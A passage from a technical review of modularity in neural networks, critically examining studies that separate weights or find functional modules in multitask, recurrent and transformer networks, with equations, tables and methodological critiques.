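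The second argument is hard to assess because the paper prints the same numbers for these networks in its lesion table and its visualisation table, so at least one set must be wrong. The error is probably in the lesion table, because the repeated standard errors are close to those for the other visualisation scores but about a tenth of those for the other CIFAR-10 lesions.

Removing groups together can reveal functions that removing them one at a time misses. If removing A or B alone does nothing but removing both destroys a task, each can compensate for the loss of the other. Sixteen clusters make only 120 pairs, which is practical to test. But testing pairs would still miss a function that any one of three or more clusters can perform, and 16 clusters have 65,536 possible combinations.

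## Networks made modular on purpose

Researchers can also separate groups of units deliberately, rather than look for them in a trained network, and then test whether each group develops its own function. In several experiments the groups did not specialise, so separating weights is not enough to separate functions. The exceptions help to show what else a module needs.

### Two modules joined by a few links

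Béna and Goodman used a task that two modules could easily divide between them. Each module receives one handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network must output the first digit; otherwise, it must output the second. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

The modules have 25 units each in the main experiment. Every unit connects to all the units in its own module, and the researchers set the fraction p of possible connections between the modules that exist. With n units per module, each module has n² internal connections, and pn² connections run in each direction between them. The share of connections inside the modules is therefore 1/(1 + p), and Newman's null model predicts a half, so

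$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| fraction p | links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.11 | about 69 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Q gets close to its maximum of 0.5 while many links between the modules remain. At a Q of 0.4, there are still 69, and each carries a continuous value at every time step. Identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits, so the links have ample capacity for the modules to share the digits themselves, not just whether they are odd or even.

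Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activity, they silenced one module and measured how much harder each digit became to read, and they checked how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. For the classifier, they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. With s<sub>A1</sub> for module A's score on digit 1, and so on, the specialisation of the network is

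$$F=\frac{1}{2}\left|(s_{A1}-s_{A2})-(s_{B1}-s_{B2})\right|$$

Suppose a classifier reads module A's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 46%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.4. F is 0.5 if module B has the same scores with the digits swapped, and zero if both modules favour the same digit equally.

All three measures stayed low until Q was almost at its maximum, then rose sharply. Béna and Goodman's earlier experiments with 100-unit modules give clearer thresholds. Two of the measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which meant that fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible links in each direction were present. A third measure, based on trained weight masks like those of Csordás and colleagues, rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4.

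A digit can be read from a module's activity even if the module did not compute it. In the earlier study, a retrained output layer could classify the digits very accurately even when the recurrent weights were random, because the activity still contained much of the original image. The researchers therefore passed the activity through a bottleneck of five units, which could hold the identity of a digit but little else about the image.

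### Scarce resources, inputs and timing

The number of links mattered most for specialisation when each module had its own input. Module size mattered more when both modules received both digits. In that case, modules with too few units to recognise both digits on their own specialised, though less strongly, but there was little reason to divide the work when they had spare capacity.

Specialisation also depended on the structure of the inputs. The researchers varied how often the two digits were the same. A strong relationship between the digits prevented specialisation, because information about one digit then also reveals a lot about the other. Giving the modules letters from two separate sets increased specialisation.

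Networks with a separate output for each module specialised less than networks with a shared output. In the former, the more confident module gave the answer, and one module often made nearly all the decisions, so it needed information about both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that a division between deciding and supplying context is arguably also specialisation, but their measures do not detect it.

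A single score also can't show how specialisation changes over time. When the images were constant and the modules had many links, specialisation fell as soon as the modules communicated, then levelled off. With noisy images, which provided new information at every step, it kept falling. In another experiment, the digits appeared at different moments. A module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other module's digit, and it did this faster when there were more links. The wiring was fixed throughout, so no measure of the weights could have tracked these changes.

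Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their task may be too simple to require specialised modules. They also measured only the two modules they had built, so they could have missed functional groups that included units from both. Their result still shows that a high Q does not guarantee separate functions.

### Rewarding separation during training

A researcher can also let training do the separating. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, sorted the inputs and outputs of a layer into k clusters and defined its clusterability as

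$$C=\frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}}w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}^2}$$

Squaring gives large weights more influence, so the six-unit matrix from the start of this report scores 0.98, although only 92% of its absolute weight lies within the groups.

The search for clusters in ordinary networks used a version of spectral clustering adapted to a single layer. With two clusters, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a clusterability of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. The language model Pythia-70m gave similar results, shown here before and after fine-tuning for high clusterability.

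| clusters | chance | ordinary Pythia | after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

If the two clusters are equal in size, a score of 0.6 means that between-cluster weights are typically 82% as large as within-cluster weights. After fine-tuning, they are 13% as large.

Even 0.6 may overstate the structure in the image classifier. The chance level of 1/k assumes equal clusters, but a 72/28 split of both inputs and outputs would score 0.6 with no structure. Searching for clusters also raises the score. The researchers clustered a 64 × 64 fully connected layer, and the reasoning used earlier for the noise matrix gives about 0.6 for a layer of that size with normally distributed random weights.

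The scores below chance suggest that some input clusters were paired with the wrong output clusters. The published algorithm clusters the inputs and the outputs separately, with no stated rule for matching input clusters to output clusters. Mismatched pairs would hide real structure, so the ordinary scores are weak evidence for or against modularity, although they agree with the small gaps that Filan and colleagues found.

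C also does not correct for strong units. In the earlier network of strong and weak units, with weights of 9, 3 and 1, separating the strong units from the weak ones gives C = 82/100 = 0.82, even though Q is essentially zero.

For training, Golechha and colleagues dropped the search and assigned neighbouring units to clusters of equal size. They then minimised

$$\text{task error}-\lambda C$$

with λ set to 40 according to the text and 20 according to the list of settings. With S for the sum of all the squared weights, changing one weight affects C as follows:

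$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial w_{ij}}=\frac{2w_{ij}}{S}\times\begin{cases}1-C & \text{within a cluster}\\ -C & \text{between clusters}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore enlarges the within-cluster weights and shrinks the between-cluster weights, changing each weight in proportion to its size. As C approaches 1, the pressure to enlarge the within-cluster weights fades, but the pressure to shrink the remaining between-cluster weights does not.

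A small transformer trained with this method learned to add numbers modulo 113, and every component was almost perfectly clusterable. The pattern of frequencies in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its inputs, closely resembled that in ordinary networks trained on this task. The researchers take this as a sign that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. If so, separating the weights changed the network's wiring without changing how it calculates.

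### What the clusters did

To find out whether the clusters had separate functions, the researchers ran each network with only one cluster on, and then with only that cluster off. The first test shows whether a cluster is sufficient for a prediction, and the second whether it is necessary.

In a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. The second version of the paper presented this as evidence that modular training produces specialised clusters. A class can also depend on one part of an ordinary network, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether that happens less often in ordinary networks.

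The third version, retitled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reversed the claim. It concludes that clustered models do not specialise more than ordinary ones, although they form smaller circuits, the sets of connections a particular task needs. That conclusion covers the image classifiers, GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on Wikipedia text, and a Gemma model with about a billion parameters trained on chemistry questions. The researchers grouped the chemistry questions by meaning at two levels of detail and checked which clusters each group depended on.

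The GPT-2 results show that such tests are easy to misread. Golechha and colleagues took the words that the intact model predicted correctly and tested whether each of four clusters could predict them with the other three turned off. In the ordinary model, no single cluster was enough for about 30% of these predictions, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The second version of their paper described this as the modular model needing fewer clusters per prediction.

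But according to the appendix, the chart shows how many clusters fail when each is left on alone. In the modular model, often only one failed, so any of the other three could handle the prediction. If three clusters are interchangeable for a given word, none of them is specialised for it. GPT-2 also has connections that bypass the clustered layers, so some predictions may have survived because they barely depended on those layers.

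A likely reason why separation did not produce specialisation is that a dense layer before the clustered layer can give every cluster the same information. Clustering a layer's weights limits which units can influence each other only at that step. In the image classifier, every unit entering the clustered layer can depend on all 4,096 values from the layer before. In Béna and Goodman's network, however, a module could get information about the other digit only through the links.

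### Smaller circuits without separate jobs

Golechha and colleagues measured a circuit's size by repeatedly deleting connections that a given class did not need and calculating the share of the network that remained. On CIFAR-10, circuits in ordinary networks had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in modular networks, so the modular circuits were roughly 38% smaller.

The penalty may already have removed some of the weights that pruning would otherwise have removed. The clustered layer shown in the paper has 4,096 weights, 3,072 of them between clusters, in a network of about 270,000 weights. If that was the only clustered layer, losing those 3,072 weights could explain the whole difference in circuit size only if the modular circuits had about 5,000 weights or fewer, which is less than 2% of the network. Otherwise, clustering must also have allowed pruning to remove weights in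 other layers.

Interchangeable clusters could explain how the circuit for ships can be small even though no cluster is specialised for ships. If three clusters can each recognise a ship, pruning can delete two of them, along with the weights that feed them, and keep the third. Small circuits are therefore a separate benefit from specialisation. They leave a researcher fewer connections to trace, but a person may still be unable to understand them.

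The paper also offers a mathematical argument that modular layers are simpler. The number of nearly independent features that a layer of n units can represent grows like e<sup>n</sup>, but with k equal clusters it is closer to ke<sup>n/k</sup>. The lower count assumes that each feature stays within one cluster. Clustering the weights does not guarantee this, because a later dense layer can use a pattern spread across all the clusters.

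### Penalising long connections

Other researchers have reported modules with recognisable roles. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each unit a position in space and makes long connections expensive. The training minimises

$$\text{task error}+\lambda\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}|w_{ij}|$$

where d<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between two connected units, with a similar charge for biases. Gradient descent can leave two strongly connected units far apart, so the method also periodically swaps units within a layer, along with their connections, when this shortens the wiring. Unlike the clusterability penalty, this method requires no list of groups in advance.

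One network was trained to calculate two formulas, one using inputs 1 and 3 and the other using inputs 2 and 4. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula. Here separation does imply specialisation, because the split runs from the inputs to the outputs. If no path joins input 1 to the second output, that output cannot depend on input 1.

Much of this separation came from making the network sparse. Q for these two formulas was 0.21 with ordinary training, 0.51 with an L1 penalty and 0.58 with the full method. The distance penalty mattered more for handwritten digits, where the three values were 0.07, 0.10 and 0.24. Accuracy on the digits fell only from 98.5% to 98.2%.

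In a network that added numbers modulo 59, by contrast, all three modules worked on the same sum, even though they were clearly visible and Q was high, at 0.54. Removing them one at a time reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority decision. The comparison is loose, since a majority vote among three usually gives the same result without one of the voters. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the answer and the network needs all three to determine it. Either way, nobody could identify a separate sub-task for each module from the gaps between them alone.

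*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, applied the method to a recurrent network with 400 units on a 20 × 20 grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, many of which shared sub-tasks. The researchers grouped the units by how much their activity varied in each task. Units in the same group were closer together on the grid than in almost all of 10,000 random rearrangements. In networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty, units in the same group were no closer together than in random rearrangements.

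The study grouped units by activity and then tested the groups by position, so the comparison is not circular. But the researchers note that networks trained on such tasks can form functional groups without a distance penalty. The penalty's clearest effect was to place units with similar activity near each other. The study did not remove the groups to test what they do.

Spatial training may also make circuits easier to find. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) compared five ways of training a digit classifier. To look for a circuit that detects circles, Nainani showed the network a 3, replaced one unit's activity with that unit's activity for an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for an 8. A second comparison used 5 and 6.

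Nainani reports that the full method produced better, sparser circuits and that the search found them faster. The search keeps a fixed number of the most influential units in each layer, so it returns a circuit whether or not the network has a distinct circle detector. The results therefore support the claim that the method helps circuit searches, but they don't show that the units specialise in circles.

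### Making modules compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the weights unconstrained and controlled which module handles each image. They divided a layer into modules, measured the overall activity of each, and switched off all but the most active one. A softmax function also converted the activities into a set of probabilities q(x) for each image x. Training added the following term to the task error:

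$$\text{average of }H(q(x))-H(\text{average of }q(x))$$

H is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and largest when the probability is evenly spread. The first part encourages a clear choice for each image, and the second encourages equal use of the modules across images. With four modules, the best possible value is −ln 4, or about −1.39. Sending every image to the same module would score 0, and so would giving all modules equal probability for every image.

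The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with Golechha and colleagues' penalty on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how much the most active module reveals about the class, out of a maximum of 1.39.

| training | accuracy | information about the class |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 |
| clusterability penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 |
| competition | 57.8% | 0.649 |

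The clusterability penalty barely increased the link between modules and classes, while competition increased it about eighteenfold. Competition never used the class labels to choose a module, but it rewarded consistent differences in which images activated each module, so some specialisation by input was expected. Notably, these differences followed meaningful categories, such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict.

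Removing modules gave less clear results. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it activated most often, then measured the gap, in percentage points, between the damage that removing a module did to its own classes and the damage it did to the others.

| training | gap, second layer | gap, third layer |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| clusterability penalty | 21.9 | 13.9 |
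| competition | 11.0 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the clustered network was about twice as specialised as the ordinary one, and in the second layer it was more specialised than the network trained with competition. But its modules were very uneven: in the third layer, one module was the most active for 86 of the 100 classes, whereas with competition each module was the most active for between 23 and 28. The test is also biased towards finding a gap in any network, since removing the module that responds most to a class will probably hurt performance on that class more than on others. Each kind of network was trained only once, so it remains unclear whether the clusterability penalty adds some specialisation.

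Even the competing modules were not fully separate. In the second layer, removing one lowered accuracy by 22 points on its own classes and by 11 on the others, so many images must have gone to a module other than the usual one for their class. In a variant that kept all the modules on during training, the choice of module still became informative about the class, but the modules worked poorly alone because they still relied on one another.

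### Could the tests have used the wrong scale?

The clusters may still have specialised, but in something the tests didn't measure. A cluster might handle fur or wheels instead of whole classes, or the right modules might be larger or smaller than the chosen ones. Golechha and colleagues say they may have looked at the wrong level of detail.

Module size affected specialisation in Béna and Goodman's experiments. Rossigneux and Haroun found that modules were more strongly linked to classes in later layers than in earlier ones, at 0.66 in the third fully connected layer and 0.41 in the first. The competing modules also matched broad categories better than one would expect from a test of single classes.

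The comparison between training methods weakens the reply for image classifiers. With 4, 8 or 16 modules, training with the clusterability penalty reached only 3–4% of the maximum possible information about the class, while training with competition reached 43–47%. Both methods used the same layer, images and numbers of modules, so specialisation was both possible and detectable at those scales.

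Rossigneux and Haroun also compared separately trained networks with different numbers of modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module when there were four, 28% also shared one when there were eight, compared with 14% expected by chance. Under the clusterability penalty, the figure was 22%, slightly below the 24% expected by chance. If the clusters had handled broad categories when there were four and narrower ones when there were eight, more pairs should have stayed together.

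These results do not rule out clusters that specialise in textures or shapes shared by many classes. The reply is also harder to dismiss for language models, whose possible functions are far more varied than a list of image classes or chemistry topics. But it is always possible to try another scale, so anyone making this reply needs to predict in advance which function a cluster should have, how large the cluster should be, and how much more strongly it should specialise in that function than a comparable group in an ordinary network.

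## Recurrent networks with separate functions but shared units

Golechha and colleagues' clusters had separate weights but did not perform separate functions. Conversely, two functions in a network may be separate even though the same units take part in both. Anyone who looks only for groups of units would then wrongly conclude that the functions are not separate.

### Groups that depend on the activation function

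Yang and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments. A separate rule input signals which task to perform. In the Anti task, the network receives a stimulus somewhere on a circle and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, a decision-making task, it receives two stimuli and must respond towards the stronger one.

To find out which units served which tasks, the researchers ran each task with many different stimuli. They calculated the variance of each unit's activity across the stimuli at every moment, then averaged it over time. A unit that behaves the same way whatever the stimulus has a task variance of zero, however active it is. For two tasks A and B, with V<sub>i</sub> for the task variance of unit i, the fractional task variance is

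$$\text{FTV}_i=\frac{V_i(A)-V_i(B)}{V_i(A)+V_i(B)}$$

This is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for a unit that varies only in task B.

The main networks used softplus, a smooth activation function that never gives a negative output. In one of them, units with similar task variances formed about 15 clusters. Each cluster served a subset of tasks, and silencing it mainly impaired performance on those tasks. One cluster specialised in the Anti task and its variants.

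The researchers then trained 256 networks with different designs. Among those that learned all the tasks, more than 80% of the networks with softplus or a similar activation function formed more than five clusters of units. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh cut off at zero, formed only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. The number of clusters therefore depended mainly on the activation function, even though the tasks were the same.

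Even clear clusters were hard to identify from the weights. Units in the same cluster could have very different incoming and outgoing weights because they preferred different directions on the circle. In one network, two clusters each excited themselves and inhibited the other, much like the groups in Zhu and colleagues' spiking networks. But Yang and colleagues measured this only between units whose preferred directions were within 30 degrees of each other. A KS test on all the within-group and between-group weights would include many other pairs, which could hide the pattern.

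### Why positive activity favours separate units

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) offer an explanation in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. A network can stop two computations from interfering by giving them perpendicular patterns of activity. Two patterns are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit and adding up the products gives zero. When no unit can be negative, the products cannot cancel, so each product must be zero and no unit can be active in both patterns. With tanh, units can be negative, so the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both use both units.

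Units with positive activity could still share two computations if their activity varied around a high average. Driscoll and colleagues penalised high activity during training, which discourages that solution.

The researchers trained networks on 15 tasks and measured each unit's variance in each phase of each task, such as receiving a stimulus or holding it in memory. In tanh networks, few of these variances were close to zero, so the units did not form obvious groups. But phases that resembled one another in softplus networks also did so in tanh networks. The researchers concluded that the tanh networks contained similar clusters that did not correspond to individual units. This evidence is suggestive, but they lesioned clusters only in a softplus network, so they did not show that functions in a tanh network could fail separately.

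The explanation is also incomplete. Yang and colleagues' cut-off version of tanh cannot go negative either, yet it usually produced only two clusters. Penalties on activity affected the number of clusters much less than the choice of activation function did.

### Two functions spread over two units

A network with two units shows how functions can be separate when units are not. Suppose one function keeps a fading memory of loudness, ℓ, and the other reports only the latest brightness, b. At each step,

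$$\ell_{\text{new}}=0.8\,\ell+\text{loudness},\qquad b_{\text{new}}=\text{brightness}$$

If each function has its own unit, the first unit has a weight of 0.8 on itself and the other three recurrent weights are zero. Now suppose that the units instead hold u<sub>1</sub> = ℓ − b and u<sub>2</sub> = ℓ + b. Apart from a change of scale, this rotates the two functions by 45 degrees. Since ℓ is the average of the two units, their updates become

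$$u_{1,\text{new}}=0.4u_1+0.4u_2+\text{loudness}-\text{brightness}$$
$$u_{2,\text{new}}=0.4u_1+0.4u_2+\text{loudness}+\text{brightness}$$

All four recurrent weights are now 0.4. If each unit is its own group, the within-group and between-group weights are identical and the KS distance is zero. But the functions are as independent as before. If ℓ is 3 and b is 1, the units have activities of 2 and 4. Setting both to their average of 3 erases the brightness and preserves the loudness, while setting them to −1 and 1 erases the loudness and preserves the brightness. Silencing unit 1 changes both readings to 2, so both are wrong.

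Comparing weights can also lead to the opposite error. If brightness also had a fading memory with a factor of 0.8, each rotated unit would have a weight of 0.8 on itself and no connection to the other. The comparison would then show two perfect modules, although each unit would still carry both functions.

The activation function acts on each unit separately, so rotating the activity of most trained networks would change what they compute. The units are therefore not arbitrary axes. Tanh makes mixtures relatively easy because it is nearly linear for small inputs and can output negative values. Softplus could not produce the −1 in the example because its output is always positive.

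A task whose activity lies in separate directions can also have separate units. In Battista and colleagues' five-task networks, the task with successive offers had its own cluster of units. When the rule input came on, activity for that task lay in directions nearly perpendicular to those for the other four tasks.

### Searching for separable directions

Saha and colleagues tested whether removing directions of activity, instead of units, could produce a double dissociation. They multiply the activity h of all the units by a matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

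$$Qh=(z_A,\;z_B,\;z_{\text{rest}})$$

The first part is meant for task A, the second for task B, and the third holds everything else. Three levels of modularity correspond to three kinds of Q.

At the unit level, Q only reorders the units, so each part is a group of units. At the orthogonal level, Q can rotate the activity, as in the two-unit example. At the linear level, Q can also stretch and skew the activity, as long as Q is invertible and does not stretch some directions too much more than others. The linear level helps when the functions' directions are not perpendicular. For example, if ℓ changed only unit 1 while b changed both units equally, their directions would be 45 degrees apart. No rotation would give each function a direction that could be removed without damaging the other function, but a skewed set of axes would.

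To learn Q, the researchers record activity during both tasks and train a linear readout from each of the first two parts. They adjust Q and the readouts together so that z<sub>A</sub> is enough to give the correct output for task A, and z<sub>B</sub> for task B. Then they run the original network again, and at every time step they apply Q, set one part to zero, reverse Q and let the network continue.

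Their double-dissociation index compares the intended damage with the collateral damage:

$$\text{DDI}=\max\bigl(0,\;\min(s_A,s_B)-\max(c_A,c_B)\bigr)$$

Here s<sub>A</sub> is the drop in accuracy on task A when z<sub>A</sub> is removed, and c<sub>A</sub> is the drop on task A when z<sub>B</sub> is removed. The index uses the smaller of the two intended drops and the larger of the two collateral drops, so one selective lesion cannot make up for an unselective one.

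Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, and the networks reached accuracy above 95% on every task. For Anti and DM1, which have no obvious steps in common, 74% of the units in softplus networks were specialised for one of the two tasks, meaning that their fractional task variance was above 0.5 or below −0.5. The figure for tanh networks was 30%.

| level | softplus: DDI | tanh: DDI |
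|---|---|---|
| units, ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| general linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An index of 0.47 means the smaller intended drop was 47 percentage points greater than the larger collateral drop. An index of 0.00 means removing the chosen units did at least as much collateral damage as intended damage. A search for better groups of units in tanh networks raised the index only to 0.08. The search was approximate, so a better grouping might exist, but it would have to score far higher to match the rotated directions.

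In another experiment, ten tanh networks received noisy signals about motion and colour, along with a context signal indicating which to report. Only the most flexible maps, general linear directions, produced a clear double dissociation. Groups of units and rotated directions gave an index near zero at every size tried, from 2 to 50 dimensions per function.

| part removed | accuracy on motion | accuracy on colour |
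|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| the rest | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing would give 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37 in this task.

The two functions are not fully separate. Removing everything outside the motion and colour parts lowered accuracy on both by about 15 percentage points (last row), so they also rely on something shared. The same networks contained a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks hardly depended on it.

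### Could a flexible map create the separation?

One objection is that a flexible enough search will find a dissociation in any network. A rotation of 256 dimensions has 32,640 adjustable numbers, a general linear map has 65,536, and the search also uses the task labels. Part of the flexible maps' advantage is built in, because the linear search starts from the learned rotation, which starts from the ranking of units. Every 100 training steps, the researchers score the map by how selectively its removal harms the tasks, and keep the best version.

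They tested the final maps on 500 new trials of each task. This guards against directions that fit only the noise in particular trials, but a flexible search could still create a dissociation in other ways.

Other pairs of tasks provide a better check. DM1 and a version of it with a delay between the stimuli require the same comparison, so a good method should not separate them. The best index for this pair across all the linear settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. The values were the same for DM1 and a version in which the network must ignore some of the stimuli.

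Each task has its own rule input, so removing the directions that carry the Anti rule could erase the signal that identifies the task without affecting the computation itself. DM1 and its variants also have separate rule inputs, but they did not dissociate. Separate rule inputs are therefore not enough to produce the dissociation, though they may contribute to it.

In the motion and colour networks, the researchers compared each learned map with 100 random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts in different directions. They also learned new maps after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.261 for the original maps, 0.001 for the random maps and 0.010 for the maps learned from shuffled answers, so flexibility alone did not create the dissociation.

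The same team applied the three levels to pretrained image models, looking for separate directions for a picture's content and artistic style. In one model, an image's nearest neighbours in the style part shared its style more often than its nearest neighbours in the content part did. The ratio was only 1.1 for groups of units, but 7.2 for rotated directions and 16.1 for linear ones. With shuffled labels, it stayed near 1. This experiment measured which images were similar without removing anything, so it is weaker evidence of separate functions than the lesion experiments. Some of the linear maps also stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another.

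The controls make it likely that the tanh networks separated Anti from DM1, but the size of the effect is less certain, because 0.47 is the highest value across all the linear settings and the paper gives no spread across training runs for it. The researchers also report the damage only to the two tasks in each pair, so the DM1 directions could belong to a reusable function or only to DM1. If they perform a comparison, removing them should impair the other tasks that need one and spare those that don't.

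Like Csordás and colleagues' weight masks, the method can find only functions that researchers think to test. Finding a function's directions also does not explain how the network computes that function.

### Comparing weights in the new directions

A researcher who has found separable directions could repeat the weight comparison with those directions instead of units. For a recurrent weight matrix W, the weights between the new directions are the entries of QWQ<sup>−1</sup>. In the first two-unit example, this change of directions turns the four weights of 0.4 back into one weight of 0.8 and three zeros. Saha and colleagues did not report this comparison, so it is unknown whether their functional directions are also weakly connected to each other.

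The directions would have to come from activity or tasks, because choosing them from the weights would make the test circular. For example, the random matrix of 100 units described earlier is symmetric, so using its eigenvectors as the directions makes every weight between them zero. Any division of those directions into groups would then look perfectly modular, even though the matrix is random. In a nonlinear network, two directions with zero weight between them may still not be independent, because the activation function can mix them.

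### Modules found from correlated activity

Another approach groups units by their activity. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, calculated the correlations between the units' activity and searched for the grouping with the highest Newman's Q. Their networks had 100 recurrent units. In one task, the network had to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average.

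The search found four modules in this network. Two followed the timing of the trial, and the other two tracked the accumulated difference between the signals, one rising when the other fell. When the researchers cut the connections from one difference-tracking module to the output units, accuracy fell to almost zero on trials where signal 1 was the right answer and stayed the same on the others. Cutting the other difference-tracking module's connections to the output units reduced accuracy to almost zero only on trials where signal 2 was the right answer.

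This is a double dissociation between two answers to one question. It confirms that the network used each module to produce one of the answers, but it doesn't show that the modules performed different computations. Since their activity moved in opposite directions, they could even together represent a single running total.

In a second experiment, Tanner and colleagues damaged the recurrent weights. They grouped the units by the signs of their weights from the two signal inputs, then gradually removed the positive weights within one group, strongest first, and measured how far a strong artificial signal could push the network from its decision boundary. Across 100 networks, damage to the first group weakened the response to signal 1 but had little effect on the response to signal 2, and damage to the second group did the reverse. The weights within each group therefore mattered mainly for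 one signal. The experiment does not show that they mattered more than the between-group weights, because it did not test the effect of removing the same number of between-group weights.

The researchers also silenced each unit in turn and measured how this changed the network's next step from many different states. Units with correlated activity tended to have similar effects when silenced. The correlation between similarity in activity and similarity in silencing effects was 0.59 in a network that had to remember a "go" or "no-go" signal, but only 0.26 in one that compared two signals. Modules based on activity therefore did reflect what the units contributed, but sometimes only roughly.

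The recurrent weights were a poorer guide, because units with similar recurrent weights did not reliably have similar activity. The Jacobian predicted similar activity better. It is a table of how much a small change in each unit's activity would change every unit's activity at the next moment, and unlike the weights, it depends on the network's current state. Across 50 networks per task, similarity in the Jacobian correlated with similarity in activity at an average of 0.40 for comparing signals and 0.27 for the go/no-go task, when measured at states the network passed through while doing the task. Near the states where the network's activity settles, the average correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.18.

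The modules could also change while the weights stayed the same. Tanner and colleagues trained one network on both tasks and found that they could identify which task it was performing from how its units grouped together. A fixed division of the units by weight would at best describe the network during one task and misplace some units during the other.

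## Functional modules reported in large language models

A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text so far. Golechha and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma models to have separated weights. Researchers who look for modules in ordinary language models, however, rarely compare weights. They usually group units by their activity or by how much the output depends on them, so their results concern functional modules. It is mostly unknown whether those modules are also structural.

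### Why comparing weights is hard in a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its results to it. Within each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part contains the units that most of these studies group into modules.

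No single weight joins two of these units. Each unit has weights for reading the stream and other weights for writing to it. If o<sub>is</sub> is the weight with which unit i writes to position s in the stream, and r<sub>js</sub> is the weight with which a later unit j reads that position, the direct connection between them is

$$w_{ij}=\sum_s o_{is}\,r_{js}$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. Unit 1 adds its activity to both, and unit 2 reads the first minus the second. Unit 1 has no direct effect on unit 2 because its contributions cancel. Comparing the raw weights would miss this, since all four have a size of 1.

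Using the sums instead links every unit to every unit in all later layers, which creates so many pairs that even a tiny difference between within-group and between-group weights can be statistically significant. Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized model, has 64 layers of 27,648 feed-forward units, or about 1.5 trillion pairs. If half of the pairs were within groups and the weights were independent, a KS distance of 0.000002 would give a p-value below 0.05. The sums also leave out attention and any influence that passes through the layers in between.

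Weights are also hard to compare across layers, because each layer typically rescales the residual stream to a standard size before reading it, and the stream tends to grow with depth. A weight of a given size that writes to the stream therefore usually has less effect in a late layer than in an early one, so pooling the layers can create or hide a difference between groups. Many units also respond to several unrelated features, and assigning whole units to groups cannot separate the functions of such units. Grouping rotated directions instead might separate them, as in the recurrent networks of the previous section.

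Researchers can make the graph smaller by using larger parts of the network as nodes. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links the attention heads of GPT-2 and weights each link by how many of three possible channels between the two heads are selected. Of the 144 heads, 133 form one connected graph with 717 links. A search found five communities with a Newman's Q of 0.283, and repeated searches gave similar groups. But according to the formula of Reichardt and Bornholdt, a graph with this many links per head could reach a Q of about 0.30 by chance. Q alone is therefore no evidence of modules here, although the formula is only a rough guide for such a small graph with weighted links. A better sign is that all five induction heads, which help the model continue repeated patterns, fell into the same community in every search.

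### Grouping whole weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped whole weight matrices because they considered handling the roughly 7 billion weights of a Llama model individually too computationally demanding. Each layer has seven such matrices, four for attention and three for the feed-forward part.

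Their links between matrices came from three steps:

1. ChatGPT 3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice data sets and chose which of 53 cognitive skills, such as working memory or empathy, each question required.
2. The researchers pruned the model separately for each data set, removing the weights that seemed to matter least for it. A matrix counted as important for a data set if many of its weights survived and accuracy changed little.
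3. They combined the two results into a skill profile for each matrix, and linked matrices with similar profiles.

A community search then grouped the matrices. This procedure uses the weights, because the pruning score multiplies each weight by its effect on the model's error. But it links matrices that matter for similar data sets, whether or not the matrices are strongly connected to each other.

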